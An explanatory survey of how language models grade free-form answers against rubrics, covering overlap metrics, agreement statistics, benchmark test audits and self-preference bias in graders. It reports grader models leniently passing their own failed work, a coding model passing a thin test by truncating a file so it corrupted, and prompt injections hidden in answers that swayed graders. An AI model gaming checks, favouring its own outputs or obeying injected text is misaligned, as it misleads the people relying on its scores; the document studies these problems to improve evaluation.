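# Scoring free-form AI answers against written criteria: adaptive methods and their reliability

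## What it takes to grade a free-form answer

Language models answer most requests in free-form text: advice, explanations, summaries, legal memos. To compare two models, or to train one, developers need a score for every such answer in a test set. Human experts can score them, but they are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives the example of scoring 10,000 answers once, which costs $50,000 at $5 per human judgement, while a language model costs a cent or less per answer. Developers therefore often have a second language model read each answer and decide whether it meets requirements stated in ordinary words, such as "warns the patient to seek emergency care".

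Each such requirement is called a *criterion*, and a set of criteria, often with points attached, is a *rubric*. The language model that applies the rubric is the *grader*, which many authors call a "judge", "autograder" or "autorater". The grader's decision on one criterion, usually "met" or "not met", is a *verdict*. A *fixed check* is a pass-fail test that a program runs, such as an exact match, a word count or a unit test for code.

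### Why matching words is not enough

Suppose someone writes: "My father's speech is suddenly slurred and he cannot lift his left arm. What should I do?" One good answer is "Call an ambulance now, because these are signs of a stroke." Another is "Get him to the emergency department immediately; he may have a clot in his brain." Both send the patient to emergency care for the right reason, but the only word they share is "a". A program that looks for an exact match with the first answer would mark the second wrong.

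Long before language models could grade, researchers tried to allow for different wordings by counting shared words. The best-known measure comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed to score a translation by its closeness to one or more human reference translations. Their program counts how many of the candidate's single words also occur in a reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and divides each count by the number of such sequences in the candidate. It credits a word no more often than the word occurs in any one reference, so a "translation" that consists of "the" seven times gets 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat" and not full marks. With p₁ to p₄ for the four shares,

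BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 for candidates of sufficient length and falls towards 0 as they get shorter than the references. ROUGE, a family of measures that followed in 2004 for summaries, chiefly counts how much of the reference reappears in the answer.

If the ambulance answer is the reference, the answer about the emergency department matches it on 1 of its 15 words and on no two-word sequence. Another answer could be "Do not call an ambulance now, because these are not signs of a stroke." Following this advice could kill the patient, but the answer matches the reference on 11 of its 14 words and 9 of its 13 two-word sequences.

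Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test corpora, not single sentences. They noted that it heavily penalizes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if every reference happens to use "economy of East Asia", and they expected such errors to average out over a corpus. Even then, the absolute scores mean little. One human translator scored 0.35 out of 1 against four references and 0.26 against two.

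Averaging helps less when the questions are open-ended. *RECOM* (2026) gives BLEU and ROUGE scores for five open-weight models on 11,528 questions from Reddit. The models scored 21.1% to 22.6% on single-word BLEU, while random pairings of questions and answers scored 15.6% to 17.6%. The measure distinguished relevant from irrelevant text but barely distinguished the models from one another, and their order changed with the variant of the measure. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, cites correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 between ROUGE and experts' scores on legal summaries.

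Overlap works in some settings. *CUS-QA* (2025) found correlations above 0.85 between overlap measures and human judgement when it compared whole systems on factual questions in text, probably because so many of the answers are names. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, BLEU correlated at 0.70 with the grades of human reviewers, who graded against the reference solution. Overlap seems a fair stand-in for human grading where a good answer more or less has to use the reference's words, which is not true of the stroke question. Language models cope better with paraphrase, as *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) notes for summaries, but they have biases, including *self-preference*, a tendency to grade their own answers or those of related models more leniently.

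### From prompt to score

To score an answer with a model, an evaluator sends a second prompt to a grader model. *Model Grading*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, shows the standard form of this prompt. It contains the original question, the answer under test, the criterion, and instructions to reason first and end with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. A program then records the last grade in the grader's text, or leaves the answer unscored if it finds none. The criterion can come from the test set and differ for every question, or it can stay the same throughout, as when the evaluator is testing whether a model goes along with users' false beliefs.

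A model's answer may contain text that looks like a grade or an instruction. Inspect therefore puts a fresh random code on the markers around each field and tells the grader to treat any marker without the code as part of the answer. This precaution is sensible, since Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden in answers worked on average 56.9% of the time against several rubric-based graders.

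With a whole rubric, the grader has to give many verdicts on one answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source framework that sends each criterion to the grader in a separate call, so that a good impression on one point is less likely to colour the next. Each call returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with an obligatory reason of a sentence or two. The reason lets a human reviewer check the verdict, though Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact. A program then combines the verdicts. If vᵢ is 1 for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, and wᵢ is the number of points attached, then

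score = (sum of vᵢ × wᵢ) / (sum of all positive wᵢ)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. Criteria that describe mistakes carry negative points. Nagl recommends leaving this arithmetic to code, since language models make errors in addition.

For the stroke question, a rubric might give 5 points for sending the patient to emergency care, 3 for naming a stroke and 2 for telling the family to note when the symptoms began, and take away 4 for recommending aspirin before a scan. Suppose the answer is "Get him to the emergency department immediately; he may have a clot in his brain." A grader could plausibly treat "a clot in his brain" in three ways. If it accepts the phrase as naming a stroke, the answer scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. If it rejects the phrase, the score is 0.5. If it abstains, and the evaluator has chosen to leave out criteria that the grader cannot assess, the score is 5/7, or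 0.71.

### The main choices

A program alone can check some criteria, such as a word count or whether an e-mail address matches the correct one, at almost no cost and with the same result every time. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a service that the company is now phasing out, offers string matching, text similarity, custom Python code and model graders, and advises developers to use a model for open-ended answers that code can't grade well. Developers can also combine these types. In one of the documentation's examples, half of a record's score depends on an e-mail address that must match exactly, and half on a name that may contain some misspelling.

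A model that grades answers can give coarse or fine verdicts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, distinguishes three kinds of grading. Holistic grading gives one overall score, analytic grading rates several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity separately, and atomic grading makes every criterion a yes-or-no question. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for interpretation. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a grader on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. It matched the label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded scales, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was within one step in 85% to 93% of cases. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only one criterion was yes-or-no. Graders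 also agree more often on yes-or-no labels because there are fewer ways to disagree, and Nagl points out that part of this agreement comes from throwing information away.

Grading an answer as a whole sometimes works better than grading it item by item. Chen, Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which graders who judged the whole answer against a detailed rubric did better than item-by-item graders on tasks where completeness mattered. Splitting the grading into separate items made it harder to notice what the answer had left out.

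Evaluators also have to decide whether to show the grader a reference answer. According to Nagl's review, graders without one agree with experts only on questions the graders can answer themselves, which is a serious limit when the model under test is as strong as the grader. But a single reference favours answers that follow the same reasoning. The BenGER grader disagreed with human reviewers most on presentation and on results reached by different reasoning from the reference. A rubric can avoid some of this bias by stating what any good answer must contain, if its author has thought of other valid approaches.

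The grading described so far is *pointwise scoring*, in which the grader reads one answer on its own. In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many such comparisons yield a ranking, but they don't show whether the winning answer is good, and the result can depend on which answer comes first or which is longer. A pointwise score against a rubric doesn't depend on the other answers, so it suits a developer who needs to know what share of answers meets a standard.

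### What "adaptive" can refer to

"Adaptive" can describe several arrangements. Most often, the criteria adapt to the prompt. An evaluation service from Google Cloud, for example, generates a separate list of tests for each prompt. Criteria can also adapt to the answers. The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues describes methods that compare a preferred answer with a rejected one and turn the differences into criteria. During training, the criteria can change along with the model. One method in the survey, OnlineRubrics, compares the current model's answers with those of a reference model at each training step and writes new criteria from the comparison.

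An *adaptive rubric* is one that a system generates or revises automatically in any of these ways. A *static rubric* is one that its author fixes before any grading begins. It may cover a whole test or a single prompt, though Google Cloud uses "static" only for one rubric that applies to all prompts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly strict static system called RULERS. It turns a human rubric into a detailed checklist once, stores the checklist with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any alteration, and applies it unchanged to every text. The checklist is fixed because a grader that rereads a rubric each time may interpret it differently when the phrasing or order of the criteria changes.

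A method can also keep the criteria fixed and adapt how often it grades each answer. A grader's scores vary much more for some answers than for others, but evaluators usually grade every answer equally often and take the average. The method of Saha and colleagues instead gives the next grading to the answer with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of its scores and n is the number of gradings so far. Each answer therefore gets gradings in proportion to its variance. With 100 gradings for three answers whose variances are 1, 1 and 8, the split is 10, 10 and 80, and the standard error is about 0.32 for all three. An equal split would give the third answer a standard error of 0.49. The variances aren't known beforehand in practice, so the program first estimates them from a few gradings of each answer. In experiments, it reached the same worst-case error as the nearest workable alternative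 with about half the gradings. The mathematics assumes that the grader's errors average out to zero. If a grader always overrates a certain kind of answer, extra gradings make the average score more precise without correcting that bias.

Other systems vary the grader. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) selects a new panel of graders for each item, using a trained predictor to estimate how reliable each grader will be. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests cascades, in which a cheap grader handles what it can and passes the rest to a more expensive one. On seven of nine test sets, a cascade could match the best single language-model grader for less than half the cost, and on a set of chemistry answers it could do so for 5.6% of the cost.

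Google Cloud's adaptive rubrics consist of pass-or-fail items, and the company compares them to unit tests. Adaptive rubrics differ from fixed checks in who writes the test, when they write it, and whether a program or a model applies it. A developer can write "under 100 words" months in advance and let a program count. In an adaptive rubric, a model that has just read the stroke question may write "Tells the family to note when the symptoms began," and another model then has to decide whether a given sentence satisfies it. Mixed forms are also common, such as a criterion that a physician writes and a model applies. With a fixed check, the main worry is whether the test captures what matters. With an adaptive rubric, there is also a risk that the model writing the test chooses badly or that the model applying it misreads the answer.

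### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory names two concerns about scores, reliability and validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) recounts how psychologists, educational researchers and political scientists developed the theory for tests and surveys. *Reliability* is how far a score stays the same when the run, the grader or the wording changes and the answer does not. *Validity* is how far the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Reliability is easier to test, because an evaluator can grade the same answers again. UK AISI warns that grades for borderline answers can change from run to run under default settings. Setting the grader's temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it, according to UK AISI.

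A grader can be perfectly reliable and still useless if it gives the same verdict regardless of the answer's content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven graders whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, then edited the claims in two ways. Some edits altered only the style or format. Others changed the correct verdict, for instance by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins or by deleting a "may"; human annotators confirmed the direction of these changes. The graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style and format edits. Testing only those edits would have missed that the graders changed their verdict after just 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

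### Measuring agreement with experts

The usual evidence for validity is agreement with human experts on a sample of answers. How good the agreement looks depends heavily on the measure. Suppose experts judge 100 criteria and mark 90 as met and 10 as not met. Grader A marks all 100 as met. Grader B matches the experts on 81 of the 90 met criteria and 6 of the 10 unmet ones.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
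|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| F1 on "met" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1 on "not met" | 0 | 0.48 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the experts agree. Grader A has the highest accuracy, although it would give the same verdicts without reading anything.

The *F1 score* for a verdict such as "not met" combines the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that are right with the share of the experts' "not met" verdicts that the grader finds. It equals 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of times both say "not met" and e is the number of times they disagree. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Grader A's F1 score is 180/190 = 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

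*Cohen's kappa* starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side says "met":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Experts mark "met" 90% of the time and grader A does so 100% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. For ordered scales such as 1 to 5, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. On student essays graded by GPT-4o, Hong and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71 with RULERS and 0.44 when the model simply read the rubric and gave a score. Unlike the simple method, RULERS used 200 human-scored essays to adjust its scale. Hong and colleagues also ran controls that gave the baselines the same adjustment, and they conclude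 that it does not explain the whole gain.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that macro-F1 and kappa change with the share of met criteria in the sample, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. This makes figures from different test sets hard to compare. If grader B had the same error rates on a sample of 50 met and 50 unmet criteria, its kappa would rise from 0.41 to 0.50 and its macro-F1 from 0.70 to 0.74, while its accuracy would drop to 75%. Collot and colleagues prefer *balanced accuracy*, the average of the grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. For grader B that is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75 on either sample. In 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, selecting by balanced accuracy found the grader that best ranked a set of models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy.

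For total scores, as opposed to single verdicts, many studies report a *rank correlation* such as Spearman's, which is 1 when the grader and the experts put the answers in the same order and 0 when the two orders are not systematically related. It does not measure whether the scores are too high or too low. As Nagl remarks, a grader that gives every exam three points too many can still reach a correlation of 1. Such an error doesn't affect the ranking, but it can decide whether a student passes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, the overall rank correlation was 0.81, although the grader's scores were 0.17 too high on average.

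All of these measures treat human labels as the standard, so it matters which humans supplied them. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used models from the older Qwen2.5 family to score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The largest model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Noise does not explain the gap, because the crowdworkers agreed well among themselves. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's scores did. Both groups received the same instructions, but the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores. It is not known why the two groups diverged.

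## Instructions a program can check, regraded by models

Human labels are a weak standard if two groups of raters disagree as much as the experts and crowdworkers in Narayanan's study. Some requirements don't need human labels because a program can check them. If a user asks for an answer without commas, a program can search the answer for commas, using little compute and getting the same result every time. Researchers use such requirements to test models directly and to count how often model graders are wrong.

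### Fixed checks for text

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each contain at least one checkable instruction. The 25 kinds of instruction include writing 450 to 500 words, using a keyword a given number of times, answering entirely in capital letters and using no commas. Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what would count as following them.

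Even these simple checks are sometimes wrong. One instruction asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks break the exact match and the answer fails. IFEval therefore has a second, looser score. The program also tries the answer without formatting marks, without its first line and without its last line, and accepts it if any version passes. The looser score accepts the bolded sentence, but it also accepts some answers that are too long, since dropping a line can bring them under a word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions by the strict score and 85.4% by the loose one.

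The bigger limit is that a program can express few criteria. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words. The sample answer names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but it passes because it is short, and it would also pass with an invented name. Later benchmarks added more varied and more complex constraints. At least one of them, the Chinese CFBench, relies mainly on a checklist that a language model applies, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026).

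### Unit tests and their audits

Unit tests are fixed checks that run submitted code and compare its behavior with the expected behavior, so in principle any correct solution passes, however it is written. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, uses two sets of tests for each problem. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and catches changes that break something else. A model's solution must pass both sets, which the model is not shown.

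OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had already screened for unfair tests. The company's o3 model did not solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions against reading 59.4% as a rate for the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked problems that a model had failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would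 be about 16%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, AI agents with a human making the final decision found 200 broken (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose the latter as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

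Thin tests may be more common than that. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions by recent models that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent listed what the task description required and wrote new tests for requirements that the solution might violate. A new test counted against the solution only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, and a second agent discarded tests of anything the description didn't ask for. By this method, 34.4% of the solutions broke a requirement. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which supplied most of the solutions. In one DeepSWE task, the official test only checked that one compressed file was shorter than another. The model's code made the file short enough by cutting off the end, which corrupted it. The 34.4% figure itself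 includes some grading errors, since language models decided what each description required.

Adding tests can also make a benchmark less fair. SWE-ABS is a tool that generates extra tests, and its developers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 Verified tasks were tied to the behaviour of one reference solution. In another benchmark, *CodeAssay* (2026), an audit changed 170 of 1,890 verdicts, turning 83 passes into failures and 87 failures into passes. These errors nearly cancel out in an average score, but each one still gives an individual program the wrong verdict.

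### Twelve models grade the same items

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models grade answers against requirements that a program can check. The criteria were the individual instructions in IFEval and the 5,685 unit tests for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Twelve models from five families, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced answers and then graded everyone's, including their own. A program had already determined the correct verdict on each criterion, so the researchers could count every grading mistake.

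On IFEval the graders' accuracy ranged from 81% to 91%. The models had failed only 1,030 of 10,008 instructions, so a grader that marked every instruction as met would have reached about 90%. Gemma 3 4B came close to doing that. It passed 141 of the 143 instructions it had itself failed and 96% of those that unrelated models had failed, yet its accuracy was 89%. GPT-5, which reached 91%, caught most failures, and most of its mistakes were rejections of answers the program had accepted.

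On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 graded with 97% accuracy. About 27% of the test results there were failures, so a grader that passed everything would be about 73% accurate.

### Measuring self-preference

A grader that passes many of its own failed items may simply be lenient to everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore compare two rates:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failed items that the grader passes) / (the same share for unrelated models, averaged over those models)

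Unrelated models are those outside the grader's family. A ratio of 1 means the grader is as lenient to itself as to unrelated models. The table shows the largest grader from each family.

| Grader | IFEval: own failures passed | IFEval: unrelated failures passed | Ratio | LiveCodeBench: own failures passed | LiveCodeBench: unrelated failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 88% | 1.08 | 52% | 51% | 1.03 |
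| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 71% | 1.12 | 78% | 58% | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 80% | 62% | 1.30 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 15% | 1.47 | 38% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 37% | 0.98 | 30% | 17% | 1.78 |

Eleven of the twelve graders had a ratio above 1 on IFEval, though often only slightly. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 2.53), but this estimate is one of the least certain because GPT-5 had failed only 32 instructions, of which it wrongly passed 7. The evidence is stronger for Qwen 3 235B, which wrongly passed 52 of its own 65 failures (interval 1.11 to 1.48).

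GPT-5's 97% accuracy on LiveCodeBench is compatible with its ratio of 20 because the two figures count different things. GPT-5's own programs failed only 337 tests, and as a grader it wrongly passed 128 of those, or 38%. For unrelated models the average rate was 1.9%, and dividing 38 by 1.9 gives the ratio of 20. But GPT-5 gave about 68,000 verdicts in all, so the 128 mistakes lower its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. They would raise GPT-5's own pass rate by about 2.3 points if it made no mistakes in the other direction. That is enough to change the order of two closely matched models, but it is a much smaller effect than the ratio of 20 suggests.

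The ratio also depends on how strictly the grader judges unrelated models. A grader that passes 96% of their failures can't have a ratio above 1.04, even if it passes all of its own. Gemma 3 4B's ratio of 1.03 on IFEval therefore doesn't show that it is impartial. Conversely, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning set to low, medium or high effort, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

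### How much of it is real

A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than a weak model's, and so harder for any grader to detect. Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how well all twelve graders had judged them, then recomputed the ratio among programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 except among the easiest programs to grade, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. When they compared only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, GPT-5 passed its own programs 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the factor of 20. The exact size of the remaining effect is uncertain because each problem has about 32 tests, and one misjudged program can produce dozens of wrong verdicts. The published intervals are calculated as if those verdicts were independent, so they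 are probably too narrow.

The standard itself may also contain errors. OpenAI's first audit found flawed tests in most of the problems that a strong model kept failing. If the same is true of GPT-5's few failures on IFEval and LiveCodeBench, some of its passes that were counted as wrong may have been right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most reported self-preference comes from uncertainty. A model that can't solve a problem is also bad at judging answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer roughly at random. They repeated four earlier studies of pairwise comparison, replacing the grader's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the grader picks the substitute just as often, it isn't favouring itself. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On AlpacaEval,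 a set of general requests, the remaining self-preference was about zero for the Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but 11.9 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Roytburg and colleagues used older models, mostly small ones. The comparison on tests that two models had both failed is a similar control, and GPT-5 still showed bias there. The raw figures in much of this literature are probably far too high, but some capable graders probably do favour their own work.

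Answer quality can also distort measurements of graders' bias towards their own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models compare one another's answers in pairs. When they measured whether each grader supported its own family more than the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly at all, largely because Qwen's answers were better. When they held the answers fixed and compared the graders, all four families favoured their own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

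Researchers disagree about the cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists two main candidates, that graders recognise their own text and that they prefer text they find easy to predict. There is some evidence for both, though neither result below shows causation. Pombal and colleagues asked nine graders whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.88 for their own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. Awuni and colleagues found that graders could more easily predict text from their own model family, and adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%.

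### Rubrics, overall scores and pairwise choices

Pombal and colleagues also asked the open-weight graders to judge IFEval answers in other ways. In direct scoring, the grader gives the fraction of criteria an answer meets. For pairwise comparisons, the researchers showed the grader each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. To compare the methods, they took pairs in which one answer actually met fewer instructions and counted how often the grader failed to rank that answer lower.

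Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in direct scoring or rubric grading, and rubrics had no clear advantage over direct scoring. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a grader recognises its own answer more easily when it sees another answer beside it. Giving the grader one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than giving it the whole list, so the separate calls that Rao and Callison-Burch recommend may slightly increase self-preference. The researchers left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of these comparisons to save money, so we don't know whether the same order holds for them.

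### What a panel repairs

If every grader favours its own answers, a vote among graders from different families should remove much of the bias, which repeated gradings by a single model can't do. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of the five graders in the table above, so GPT-5 could pass one of its own failed tests only if two other graders agreed. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, it fell from 1.47 to 1.10 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.30 to 1.19 for Qwen's, but none of the IFEval changes was statistically significant.

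The panel can't correct mistakes that its members share. On some tests, all twelve models failed, so the only correct verdict is "not met", and any agreement beyond chance must come from graders making the same mistake. The five graders agreed more than chance would predict on these tests, both on LiveCodeBench and on IFEval.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the problem. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the standard. If k is the number of graders and r the average correlation between their errors, then

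effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9/4.13, or 2.2, effective votes. Adding more graders of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators themselves disagreed, so errors may be less correlated on clear-cut criteria. But the graders also provided only 2.0 effective votes on a separate test in which they chose the better of two answers.

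The best single grader in Kohli's panel was right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the whole panel, and it beat the panel on two further sets of sentences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar result for graded scales, where the median score of three or four graders did not clearly beat the most accurate grader on any of seven test sets. An evaluator who doesn't know which grader is best can still gain from a panel, since the average member of Kohli's panel was right only about 68% of the time. The choice of members also matters, as Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel that gave all model families equal weight.

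### Medical criteria without a program

Pombal and colleagues repeated their experiment on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. No program can decide whether an answer meets these criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of a panel of five large models as the standard. They compared each grader's scores with the panel's and subtracted the grader's average deviation, so that general leniency would not count as favouritism. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6. Not every grader favoured itself. Five of the twelve had ratios below 1, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.71, was clearly stricter with its own answers than with those of unrelated models.

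A panel of models is a doubtful standard for measuring this bias, because its members voted on their own answers and those of models in the same family. When the researchers excluded each grader's family from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and that of GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so the original panel had understated the bias. A panel can also overstate it, since GPT-5 may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the panel was wrong.

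Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference is worse for criteria with negative points and for subjective topics. Negative criteria had a small effect, raising the odds of an overly generous verdict by 8% more when the grader was judging its own answer. Conversations about emergency referrals and global health each roughly doubled those odds. Subjectivity alone doesn't explain the pattern, because criteria about communication quality showed no more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

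Newer models have the same bias in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The bias appeared with or without a rubric of five rating scales. Telling the models which one had written each answer slightly weakened the bias.

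## Medical answers graded against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, on which Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference, is the main example of static rubrics that experts write separately for each prompt. OpenAI published it in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with laypeople and some with professionals, and each ends with a message that the tested model must answer. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), 262 physicians contributed to it over 11 months. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

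Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many and cover general requirements, such as referring emergencies promptly.

### Points and penalties

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one worth +7, "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and one worth −8, "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose".

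The grader, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, gets the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of part of the benchmark, reproduces the grader's instructions. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, but it need not cover every example listed after "such as". For a negative criterion, the grader checks only whether the answer fits the description, so "met" lowers the score. As in the stroke example, a program then adds up the points of all met criteria and divides by the sum of the positive points.

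Suppose a mother writes that her six-week-old daughter has a fever of 38.5 °C. A rubric might give 8 points for sending the baby to emergency care, 5 for asking whether she is feeding normally, and −6 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. The answer "Take her to the emergency department now, and give her a little aspirin for the fever" meets the first and third criteria, so it scores (8 − 6)/(8 + 5) = 2/13, or about 15%.

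An answer that only recommended aspirin would score −6/13, or −46%. HealthBench keeps such negative scores and limits only the average over many answers to between 0 and 100%. Some later papers that use the method, including *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), limit each answer's score instead. If one answer scores 8/13 and a dangerous one scores −6/13, the average is 8% under HealthBench's rule but 31% when each score is limited, because the dangerous answer then counts as 0, the same as a useless one.

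Some rubrics also count one failing twice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, and loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. It earns 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. One medical assistant recommended fluids but never mentioned calling for help, so it scored −3 out of 25. With a call for help at the top, it would have scored 17.

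### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, on the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 of the physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairings of an answer with a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each pairing. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against their verdicts was 0.709.

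With that share of met criteria, a grader that always chose "met" would have a macro-F1 of 0.44, and one that guessed at random in the right proportions would reach 0.50. If GPT-4.1 marked criteria as "met" about as often as the physicians did, a macro-F1 of 0.71 means that its verdicts differed from theirs roughly 21% of the time, with an F1 of about 0.87 on "met" and only 0.55 on "not met". The physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the pairings, so GPT-4.1 predicted one physician's verdict about as well as another physician would have.

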